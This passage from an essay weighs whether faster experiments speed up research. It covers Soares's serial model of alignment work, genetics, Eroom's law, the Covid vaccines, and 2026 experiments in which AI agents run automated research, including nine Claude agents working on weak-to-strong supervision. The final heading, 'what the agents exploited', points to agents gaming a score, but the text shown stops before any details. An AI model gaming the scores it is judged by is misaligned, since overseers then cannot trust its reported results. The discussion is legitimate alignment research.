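Soares describes serial alignment work as mainly finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, which suggests that researchers spend little of it on experiments. He compares it to developing general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and he thinks each required someone to withdraw for years and rework the basic ideas. Some fields also form around subtly bad concepts. A new generation then has to learn those concepts well enough to understand the problem, while being young enough to look for a different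 approach. Soares considers even 25 years fast if alignment needs several rounds of this. He sees observing how existing models behave as more parallel, because many people can do it at once, and quick experiments are especially useful for this kind of work.

### Replies to the serial model

The model's conclusion follows from numbers that Soares assumed. If each of the four serial chunks took ten years, the whole job would take ten years. If the chunks kept their original lengths but had to be done one after another, it would take a hundred. One reader asked whether anybody had tried to estimate what fraction of alignment research is serial, which is the most important estimate missing from the model.

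Another reader objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theoretical work, which are unusually serial. Engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of the model answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers become useful only once somebody has worked that out. This answer is more convincing for plans to align a superintelligence than for work on present models, where researchers already have faults to fix and scores to improve.

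Some readers doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. Rough practical methods might be enough to align AI systems about as capable as people, and those systems could then help align the next ones, as in Leike's plan. The plan works only if alignment stays ahead of capability at every step, so developers might have to wait before training a more powerful model.

The most important reply about the value of fast experiments is that experiments can supply missing concepts. One reader gave an example from interpretability. The features that shallow networks learn from images of handwritten digits make little sense to people, but the features that deeper networks learn from photographs are mostly interpretable. Researchers with only the shallow networks would have had little to build on. If experiments lead to discoveries like this, they shorten the serial chunks as well as the parallel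 ones. But researchers in this example gained from studying a better network, and it is less clear what they would have gained from quicker runs.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, each new researcher with an original vision tends to start a new line of research. Soares saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early figures, and thought that later arrivals had not sped up either of them. Assistants and practical support might make a researcher with an original vision about twice as fast. In Soares's illustration, every programme succeeds after exactly 30 years, so the field needs 30 years from the start of the earliest programme, no matter how many other programmes start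 later.

This result depends heavily on the time to success being exactly 30 years. One reader suggested treating it as random instead, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success at every moment. The average wait for the first success among n independent programmes is then 30/n years. With ten programmes, it is three years, the same as if ten researchers had combined their efforts perfectly.

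Both assumptions are extreme. An intermediate version gives every programme a minimum of ten years, followed by a random wait that averages 20. The expected time to the first success is

10 + 20/n

or 12 years for ten programmes and 10.2 years for a hundred. Extra programmes help a lot at first, but they can't reduce the minimum. Soares accepts that real paths differ in length and that more people help at least a little. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long the shortest workable path must take.

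Fast experiments could help researchers find that path. Several readers thought that most research directions lead nowhere, but that nobody can tell which ones without investigating them. A researcher who can recognize a dead end in a week can try far more directions in a career than one who needs five years. This saves time only if a short experiment can distinguish a dead end from a good idea that needs more work.

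Other replies questioned whether alignment is special in this respect. One reader pointed out that no complex software project speeds up in proportion to its staff, and that researchers who struggle to coordinate a team may lack management experience. Liang similarly cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project increases the communication it needs. Another reader blamed the field's culture, arguing that academic journals push researchers to build on earlier work, whereas people who publish on forums can reinvent an idea in their own terms and get more attention for it. If so, better incentives could make researchers stack even if experiments got no faster.

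AI models doing research might work in parallel more effectively than people. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but that they also share biases. In Trammell's example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing, so doubling the number of researchers helps only if they do different useful work.

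Trammell adds that experiments themselves have "serial depth", meaning that many steps in a training run must wait for earlier steps to finish. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs technical advances, such as faster chips, to shorten each one. Buying more hardware therefore does more to increase the number of experiments than to shorten r, the time that researchers wait for any one of them.

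### Safety research compared with other AI research

The worry about serial work goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). FAI means Friendly AI, an early term for aligned AI. Yudkowsky argued that economic growth speeds up AI research in general but helps safety work less, because safety work depends more on insights that build on one another. Slower growth would then leave more time to solve alignment. The same argument applies to fast experiments, because they also help people make AI more capable.

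Christiano doubted the argument, and in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay he listed five claims it seemed to need. One was that serial depth is the main extra difficulty of safety research compared with other AI work. He didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of the five claims more than a 50% chance, and he gave all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost any event, including the moon landing, look improbable by breaking it into enough supposedly necessary steps. He gave odds of between 2:1 and 4:1 that safety has insight-heavy problems which parallelise worse than other AI research. These are personal judgements, and neither man had measured how parallel the two kinds of research are.

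*Economic growth and parallelization of work* accepts Yudkowsky's other assumptions but reaches the opposite conclusion. If better tools make every researcher faster while the number of researchers stays the same, one person can do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done. Each researcher in effect has a longer career before a successor has to learn the field from scratch. This should help most with projects that don't parallelise well. The essay allows an exception if growth speeds up many activities but not people's ability to think and prepare.

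In the worked example, ten four-year cycles fill a 40-year career, so a researcher who joins at the start retires as the last cycle ends. At one year per cycle, the same researcher could complete all ten and have 30 years left to use what they have learned. Soares's point about generations limits this benefit, because a field may sometimes need newcomers who can see past its founders' concepts, and faster experiments don't shorten the time those newcomers take to grow up.

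### What researchers would have to measure

Applying the cycle formula to an older science requires knowing how much of its time researchers spent waiting for experiments to finish, how many rounds of work depended on earlier results, how much a quick experiment teaches compared with a slow one, and how long final validation takes. Trial registers and laboratory records could date individual experiments. Counting the dependent rounds is harder, because a historian has to decide which experiments people could have done at the same time.

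Applying Soares's model requires estimating how long the longest serial chunk is and how much of that time is spent waiting for experiments. Settling the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano requires the same estimate for ordinary AI research. Better data from AI companies would help with part of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends that they publish their spending on computing for experiments, by domain and over time. These figures would help show how far a shortage of computing power limits automated research.

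Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided up, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. At some point, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. A related test would measure how long the groups take to reach the same result. If n agents finish S times faster than one agent, a standard formula from parallel computing estimates the serial share of the work as

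f = (1/S − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For example, if four agents finish 1.6 times faster than one, f is 0.5, so half the work behaves as if it were serial. That half includes duplicated effort and time spent coordinating, both of which better tools might reduce.

Researchers could finish an experiment like this quickly, but it needs a problem with an agreed score. Soares's claim is about problems where nobody yet knows what to score.

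## What happened when other sciences sped up their experiments

Some sciences have sped up their experiments enormously within a single lifetime. Each speedup is a natural experiment, a change that nobody arranged as a test but that people can study as one. If ideas set the pace of a field, its main discoveries should have kept coming at about the old rate after the speedup.

### From peas to flies to viruses

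Genetics sped up at least twice. Gregor Mendel worked out his rules of inheritance with garden peas, which he could breed about once a year. He spent eight years on the work before publishing it in 1866. Around 1908, Thomas Hunt Morgan began breeding fruit flies at Columbia University. A fruit fly grows from egg to breeding adult in 10 to 14 days, costs almost nothing to feed and has hundreds of offspring.

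In the 1940s some geneticists moved on to bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes. A phage enters a bacterium, multiplies, and bursts out as a hundred or more copies within about half an hour. A fly's generation is nearly 500 times as long.

| Organism | One generation | Main discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Garden pea | about a year | Rules of inheritance (1866) |
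| Fruit fly | 10–14 days | A gene tied to the X chromosome (1910); first gene map (1913); proof that chromosomes carry genes (1916); X-rays cause mutations (1927) |
| Bread mould | roughly two weeks | Genes control enzymes (1941) |
| *E. coli* and phages | 20–30 minutes | Bacteria mutate at random (1943); bacteria exchange genes (1946); phage genes are made of DNA (1952); map of the inside of a gene (1955); the genetic code is read in threes (1961) |

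The fly discoveries in the table came 5.7 years apart on average, and the bacteria and phage discoveries came 4.5 years apart. The list is short and other milestones would give different intervals, but no reasonable list would show discoveries coming hundreds of times faster with bacteria and phages than with flies. This fits the view that ideas limited the pace of discovery, although the later questions may also have been harder.

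Geneticists also had fast organisms long before they made much use of them. William Castle's laboratory at Harvard was breeding flies by 1901, nine years before Morgan noticed a white-eyed male that led him to the first gene traced to the X chromosome. Bacteria grew as quickly in the 1880s as in the 1940s, yet in 1943 biologists still disagreed about whether bacteria become resistant to a phage by random mutation or in response to exposure to it.

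Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück settled the question with an experiment that takes a few days. They grew many small cultures separately and then exposed each one to the phage. If contact with the phage caused resistance, every culture should contain a similar number of resistant bacteria. If resistance arose by chance while the cultures were growing, a few cultures should contain many more than the rest, because an early mutant would have had time to multiply. The counts varied far too much for the first explanation. Bacteriologists could have run this experiment decades earlier if somebody had thought of it.

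The first gene map came about in a similar way. In 1911 Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realised that the further apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often they should separate during reproduction. He took home results from the group's existing fruit fly crosses and worked out the order of several genes in one night. He needed no new experiment, but he relied on a large set of crosses, which the group could hardly have accumulated so soon with peas.

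The flies' rapid breeding also led Morgan's group to new questions. Morgan had taken up the flies partly to study evolution, but crosses made to study one mutant kept producing others, until mapping them became the group's main work. The historian Robert Kohler therefore compared the laboratory to a breeder reactor.

### What else changed in genetics

The move to phages gave researchers far more offspring to work with, as well as shorter waits. Seymour Benzer crossed pairs of mutant phages that could not grow on a certain strain of bacteria, then spread millions of their offspring at a time on that strain. Only the rare offspring that had exchanged DNA at the right place and become normal again could grow, and each left a visible spot. This let Benzer find exchanges rarer than one in a million and map positions within a single gene. A researcher using flies would have had to examine millions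 of them to do the same.

George Beadle had spent years trying to learn how genes affect the eye colour of flies. In 1941, he and Edward Tatum switched to bread mould because it can live on a very simple diet. When a mutant could grow only with an added vitamin, they knew roughly which chemical step had failed, and they concluded that genes control enzymes. The mould breeds no faster than flies, but it gave them a clearer measurement. Barbara McClintock worked with maize, which produces only one or two generations a year, and discovered that some genes move around the chromosomes. Researchers with faster organisms had missed this.

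The research communities changed too. Morgan's students shared one small room and sent mutant flies to other laboratories, so a geneticist elsewhere could repeat a cross with descendants of the same flies. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven phages, which made results from different laboratories comparable, and the next year he started a summer course to teach newcomers the methods. Physicists joined the field, and cheap radioactive isotopes became available after the war. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used these isotopes in 1952 to show that a phage injects mainly DNA into a bacterium. Nobody knows how far genetics would have got with the fast organisms alone.

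### Collins on sciences that move fast and agree

Since about the seventeenth century, natural scientists have made discoveries rapidly and broadly agreed on earlier results. In 1994, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that the decisive change came when researchers took over families of equipment and techniques, each descended from an earlier one, and kept modifying them to produce new phenomena. Observation and experiment alone can't explain the pattern, he argued, because people did both long before then. In his account, scientists came to agree because they could win more prestige by making the next discovery than by continuing to argue about the last one.

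On this account, the social sciences have data and a scientific attitude but lack a line of research technology that reliably produces new phenomena. Evidence from social psychology supports the view that quick experiments are not enough. A typical laboratory study in that field takes each volunteer an hour or less. Yet when a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals.

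Flies and phages fit Collins's description well, and so does machine learning, where researchers copy and alter one another's models and code. His account therefore gives a reason to expect alignment to develop shared methods quickly, but less reason to trust what the field agrees on. If people stop disputing a result because new work brings more prestige, the dispute may end before anybody has shown who was right. In genetics, the next cross usually revealed a wrong conclusion, but a field whose tests can't reveal such errors could agree on one just as quickly.

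### Eroom's law

Drug discovery sped up just as dramatically, but with much more disappointing results. In most drug projects, researchers first test many molecules on proteins, cells or animals, then try the most promising ones on people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements in this early work. The number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

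Over the same decades the industry got fewer and fewer drugs for its money. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) spelled backwards. Sixty years of such halvings reduce the number by a factor of

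2^(60/9) ≈ 100

The decline is in drugs approved per dollar of R&D spending. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that annual approvals stayed around 20 to 30 until about 2010, while spending grew. This matters for a forecast in calendar years because faster screening and much more money together did little to increase the number of drugs approved each year.

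Amdahl's law explains part of this, because screening got faster but trials in people still took years. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from the investor's newsletter The Century of Biology, cites a 2024 report for the US health department that attributes only 7% of the out-of-pocket cost of developing a drug to non-clinical research, and about 68% to clinical trials and studies after approval. Even if non-clinical research were free, developing a drug would cost only 7% less, unless the research also picked better candidates for the trials. But Amdahl's law can't explain why the whole process became a hundred times more expensive, so something else must have got worse.

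The 2012 paper gave four causes. New drugs must compete with good older drugs that have become cheap, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies got used to adding money and staff whenever they had a problem. Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening improve the odds that a drug will work in people. Scannell still thinks the list is broadly right for 1950 to 2010, though he would now blame society's expectations more than the regulators.

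Only the last of these causes concerns the value of fast experiments. If competition from old drugs and stricter rules were the main causes, drug development might have become expensive even with excellent laboratory tests. Eroom's law is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that fast experiments mislead people, but it is better evidence that very large gains in one stage of research can fail to show up in the final output.

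### Has the trend turned?

The number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010. Scannell describes a "modest uptick" after that, small compared with the earlier decline. He later told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the number had "bumped around flat" since then. *The Century of Biology* cites Scannell for the view that the decline has steadily continued, but his own description should carry more weight.

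Drug approvals have gone up. The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Half of the 46 were for rare diseases, so the average new drug may help fewer patients than before. Approval today also requires very different evidence than it did in the 1960s, so counts from the two periods aren't directly comparable.

Financial returns have been mixed. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* tracks the annual return that large drug companies can expect on their research. That return fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019 and 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs known as GLP-1 therapies, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. The cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Development also slowed in 2025. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA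 Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that total development times matched the longest of the past decade, while success rates held steady.

Scannell attributes the improvement after 2010 to genetic methods making laboratory tests more predictive for some diseases. If one faulty gene causes a rare disease, researchers can build a laboratory model with the same fault and find patients who have it. They can't do this for most common diseases, where no single gene matters much. On this account, cheap sequencing eventually helped, but mainly where researchers could use it to make their tests resemble the disease more closely.

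### Why a slightly better test can beat a much faster one

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to see how the quality of laboratory tests affects the search for drugs. The model gives each candidate molecule two scores, Y for its result in a laboratory test and R for how well it would do in patients if it were fully developed. Both scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is the predictive validity of the test. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks the candidates in exactly the order of how well they would do in patients, while a test with a ρ of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

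The company then applies a cut-off. Candidates whose laboratory score is at least y move on, and the rest are abandoned. A candidate is truly good if its score in patients is at least r. The share of selected candidates that are truly good is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Screening capacity limits how high a company can set the cut-off, y. To keep only the top 1% of candidates, it sets y at 2.32 standard deviations and tests about 100 molecules for each one it keeps. For the top 0.1%, it raises y to 3.09 and tests about 1,000. A faster screen makes the stricter cut-off practical but doesn't change ρ.

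For a small worked case, suppose that 1% of all candidates are truly good, so choosing at random would succeed once in a hundred tries. The formula gives these results:

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Molecules tested per one kept | Share of those kept that are truly good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2.3% |
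| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3.0% |

If the company in the first row screens ten times as many molecules, its success rate rises from 14% to 21%. If it instead keeps its screening capacity and improves ρ from 0.4 to 0.5, the rate rises slightly more, to 23%. Improving ρ to 0.6 raises the rate more than screening a hundred times as many molecules does. When the test is nearly worthless, even a hundredfold increase in screening hardly raises the success rate. The company in the first row needs about seven candidates in clinical trials for each success, while the one with ρ at 0.6 needs about three.

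Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over a wide range of assumptions. Across much of that range, increasing ρ by 0.1 raised the PPV more than a tenfold increase in throughput did, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold change in throughput. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference in ρ small or undetectable, and a tenfold increase in throughput large.

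Throughput matters more when the test is already good and good candidates are very rare. Scannell told Lubroth that quality plus quantity is best. The model is therefore an argument against speeding up a test when doing so makes it less valid, or before knowing whether it is valid at all, but not against fast experiments in general.

### Several tests in a row

Drug companies use a series of tests, and the model covers this too. Let A be the number of good candidates at the start and U the number of bad ones. Each stage passes some fraction of the good candidates (its true positive rate, TPR) and some fraction of the bad ones (its false positive rate, FPR). After three stages, the ratio of good to bad is

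Q = (A/U) × (TPR₁/FPR₁) × (TPR₂/FPR₂) × (TPR₃/FPR₃)

The time a stage takes appears nowhere in this formula. Speed helps only if the company uses it to choose better.

Running more tests is a poor substitute for using a more valid one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of the candidates are good and every test passes the top tenth. With one test that correlates 0.9 with the outcome, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three tests at 0.6 it screens 70. Candidates that pass the single test are also more likely to be good than those that pass all of the two or three weaker tests.

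A second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test but is only weakly related to the outcome in patients. Agreement between laboratory tests is therefore poor evidence that any of them is valid. The same applies to proxies in alignment tests, where two benchmarks might rank models alike because they share a flaw.

### How good the explanation is

The model shows that a fall in predictive validity could have cancelled huge gains in screening, but it doesn't show that validity actually fell. Scannell and Bosley offer a plausible reason why it might have. Where laboratory models predicted well, as for bacterial infections or high blood pressure, companies found good drugs and then had less reason to keep looking. Research moved to diseases with poor laboratory models, such as advanced Alzheimer's. The average validity of the models still in use could then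 have fallen even if no individual model got worse.

They call this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because measuring ρ would require giving patients many drugs, including ones that failed in the laboratory. By the time a disease has enough drugs for even a rough estimate, companies have less reason to want that estimate. The choice of a normal distribution matters less, since other distributions often gave similar results. The model describes the early search, when good candidates are rare, so its numbers don't apply to late trials in which many candidates are good.

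In the early 1970s, the chemist Brian Warrington worked with James Black on drugs that reduce stomach acid. Scannell recalled to Lubroth that the team tested some of its compounds in live animals, where they could measure the fall in acid, the drug's behaviour in the body and its side effects all at once. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it was very informative. When companies later began with fast tests of how strongly a molecule binds to one protein, they often ended up with molecules that bound well but were bad in every other way. In the cycle formula, the slow method had a large r and a small N.

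Poor tests can also survive for decades because few people gain by replacing them. Scientists who admit that their models are bad may have their projects cut. A company that pays for a better model loses much of its advantage when it publishes early trial results, because rivals can then pursue the same protein. Scannell told Lubroth that using AI could repeat the old mistake, because training it on data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster.

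### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known recent example of fast medical research. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus on January 10–11, 2020. By January 13, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The United States authorised the vaccine for emergency use 340 days later. The mumps vaccine, the usual comparison for speed, took about four years in the 1960s.

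| Moderna vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | January 13 | 0 |
| First volunteer in phase 1 | March 16 | 63 |
| First volunteer in phase 2 | May 29 | 137 |
| First volunteer in phase 3 | July 27 | 196 |
| First result on protection | November 16 | 308 |
| US emergency authorisation | December 18 | 340 |

Design took about 1% of the time from sequence to authorisation, but its speed depended on slow earlier work. Scientists had learned from research on related coronaviruses, including those that caused SARS and MERS, that a vaccine should teach the body to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. They had also learned how to hold that protein in the right shape. Other scientists had worked for decades on using mRNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to a cell's protein-making machinery. Scientists lacked such knowledge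 for HIV. They identified that virus in 1983 and still had no licensed vaccine forty years later, because nobody had found a vaccine that reliably produces a protective immune response.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was ready sooner because several steps of its development overlapped. Moderna began its phase 3 trial 133 days after the first phase 1 volunteer received a dose. The phase 1 study was to follow its volunteers for a year after their second dose, so waiting for it to finish would have delayed phase 3 until at least about April 2021, nearly nine months later than it began. Animal studies went on alongside the early trials, and manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, with governments carrying much of the financial risk. The overlap saved time without making any single experiment faster, and people accepted the risk that some of the work would be wasted.

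Phase 3 still required waiting. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so no volunteer could contribute a result until six weeks after the first dose. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus in ordinary life. The regulator also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their last dose.

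The wait for infections depends on the size of the trial and on the epidemic. If n people receive the vaccine and n receive a placebo, a share λ of unprotected people fall ill each month, and the vaccine prevents a share E of illnesses, then the time needed to collect D cases is about

t = D / [nλ(2 − E)]

Moderna planned to run its main analysis after 151 cases, with about 15,000 people in each group. If 0.5% of unprotected people fall ill each month and the vaccine prevents 95% of cases, the trial needs 1.9 months of exposure. If only 0.1% fall ill each month, it needs nearly ten months. In May 2020, Adrian Hill, who helped lead the Oxford vaccine project, said its trial had a 50% chance of producing no result because infections in Britain were falling. In the United States, infections rose so fast in the autumn that Moderna's first analysis had 95 cases instead of the planned 53.

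Recruiting more people shortens the wait for cases, as in a stroke trial, but not the six weeks before that wait begins. To avoid waiting for natural infections, researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers. But for safety, such studies use young, healthy people, whose results are a poor guide to how well a vaccine protects the old and the sick.

Some harms took longer to find. In the spring of 2021, doctors began to link the mRNA vaccines to a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. The reported US rate was about 41 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29. However quickly it ran, a trial that gave the vaccine to about 15,000 people of all ages would probably miss a risk that small. Researchers found it only after millions of people had taken the vaccine.

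The vaccine makers' speed didn't spread to the rest of the industry. Phase 3 trials got 12% longer in 2024. Deloitte attributes the fast vaccine work to flexible regulation, trial plans agreed in advance and unusually well coordinated investment, and adds that the willingness to work this way faded with the emergency. The vaccine makers saved much of their time through coordination and money that other projects didn't get, and only a little through techniques that anyone could reuse.

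### Limits of these histories

In each of these cases, several causes of progress arrived together. Morgan's group had flies, a stock collection and unusually good students. The vaccine makers had mRNA, government money and a widespread epidemic. Nobody can rerun either case with one of these missing, so nobody can calculate how much of the progress came from speed.

People also remember these cases for their outcomes, phage research because it succeeded and Eroom's law because the decline it describes was so striking. Fields that sped up their experiments and then progressed at an ordinary rate get little attention. Estimating a base rate for the effect of speed would require choosing fields by a rule before looking at what each one discovered. The rule could be to include every field whose standard experiment became at least ten times faster within a decade.

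Comparing disease areas within the drug industry might work better. Researchers in every area gained access to similar improvements in sequencing and screening speed, but the quality of their laboratory models differed widely. Scannell and Bosley recommend measuring the predictive validity of these models across many diseases that already have approved drugs. If areas with good models gained far more from the faster tools than areas with poor ones, that would be much stronger evidence than the overall trend for the claim that predictive validity determines how much a field gains from faster experiments.

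## Experiments that test rapid iteration directly

Machine learning researchers can test the effect of rapid iteration directly, whereas nobody can rerun the history of genetics without fruit flies. In 2026, several groups each chose a problem, ran hundreds of quick trials on it, and checked whether the improvements held up elsewhere.

### Shared data, shared code and a score

Short runs may be only part of the reason machine learning moves fast. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the field's pace to three practices that matured together over about a decade. Researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in public challenges that rank every entry on the same task by the same score. Donoho calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility".

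A researcher who hears about another team's new result can then start the same experiment, or an altered version, within minutes. If the alteration raises the score, the researcher publishes it and others start from the improved code. This saves time on design and analysis, however long the run takes.

Donoho argues that progress is slower where one of the practices is missing. Netflix prize contestants had a common dataset and a score, but most did not share their code, so they couldn't build on one another's methods. Much clinical research uses private patient data. When researchers share data and code but have no defined task, nobody competes to improve a shared score. Donoho also notes that scored challenges sped up work on speech and face recognition decades ago, on far slower computers.

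This is one observer's reading of history, and the fields that adopted these practices also received enormous amounts of money and computing power. Donoho replies that other methods would have improved as impressively as deep learning with the same investment. He may be right, but the investment could still explain the pace, rather than the practices.

One public contest combines all three practices with very short runs. Entrants race to train a language model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed standard on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. By one classification of the records, ideas taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. The quick trials were therefore most useful for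 finding out which known ideas worked. But one of the inventions was Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training) that developers have since used on much larger models. The records omit failed attempts, so nobody knows how many trials this took.

### Seven hundred five-minute experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, automated this kind of search. His system, autoresearch, gives an AI agent a file of training code for a small language model. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, measures how well it predicts text it has not seen, and then tries another edit.

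Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours, so either the figures are rounded or some runs ended early. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster.

Short runs made this search practical even though only about 3% of the trials produced something worth keeping. A researcher who had to wait a day for each result would have needed nearly two years to run them all, and would presumably have chosen them more carefully.

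The method also works outside model training. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's software for turning templates into web pages. Willison (2026) reports that the modified software processed templates 53% faster. Karpathy thinks agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. Using a proxy assumes that it predicts the real outcome, the same assumption that caused trouble in drug discovery.

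Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, in which ordinary search algorithms have tuned models for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each method 24 hours of five-minute runs and repeated each search three times. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Every search began at about 0.991.

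| Search method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code (a mid-sized open model) | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| Best classical algorithm | 0.9768 |
| Classical algorithm combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The best classical algorithm narrowly beat the strongest agent working alone, but the gap was much smaller than the variation between repeats. Random settings, chosen with no insight, still achieved about a quarter of the classical algorithm's improvement. On this problem, a clear score and runs that needed little compute apparently accounted for much of the improvement, regardless of what chose the experiments.

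Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials. That is weak evidence of a ceiling, since only 288 full runs fit in 24 hours. Stronger models have come out since and might edit the code better.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an alignment problem. If people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, their feedback will sometimes be wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model label training examples for a stronger one. They want the stronger model to learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

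Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion weights as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student is 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

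Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each proposed ideas and ran experiments in its own workspace, and posted its findings to a shared forum. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. In the illustration above, that improvement would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

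The researchers chose small models so that each fine-tuning run would take less than two hours. Many of the agents' ideas were simple. For example, one method with a PGR of 0.75 discarded the half of the training examples whose labels fit worst with the strong model's internal representation of the text.

The human and agent scores are only loosely comparable. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The result is good evidence that many quick trials can produce a very high score on this problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of quick trials from that of more labour.

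### Where the trials started

The agents' starting directions mattered as well as the number of trials. In the main experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In a second experiment, nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, especially having the student train on its own predictions, and progressed more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they ended at almost three times the human baseline, which is somewhere below 0.69.

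The researchers also tried imposing a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and full training, and the agents did worse. Without the fixed sequence, the agents often ran a small experiment to check an idea's main assumption before starting a full run. This resembles the quick recognition of dead ends that some readers of Soares hoped for. It worked here because an assumption that failed in a small test usually meant the idea would fail too.

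### What carried over, and what the agents exploited

To test whether the two most promising methods worked beyond one dataset, the researchers tried them on new tasks. The student judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem, or a piece of code, was correct. The researchers could adjust settings but not alter the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there.

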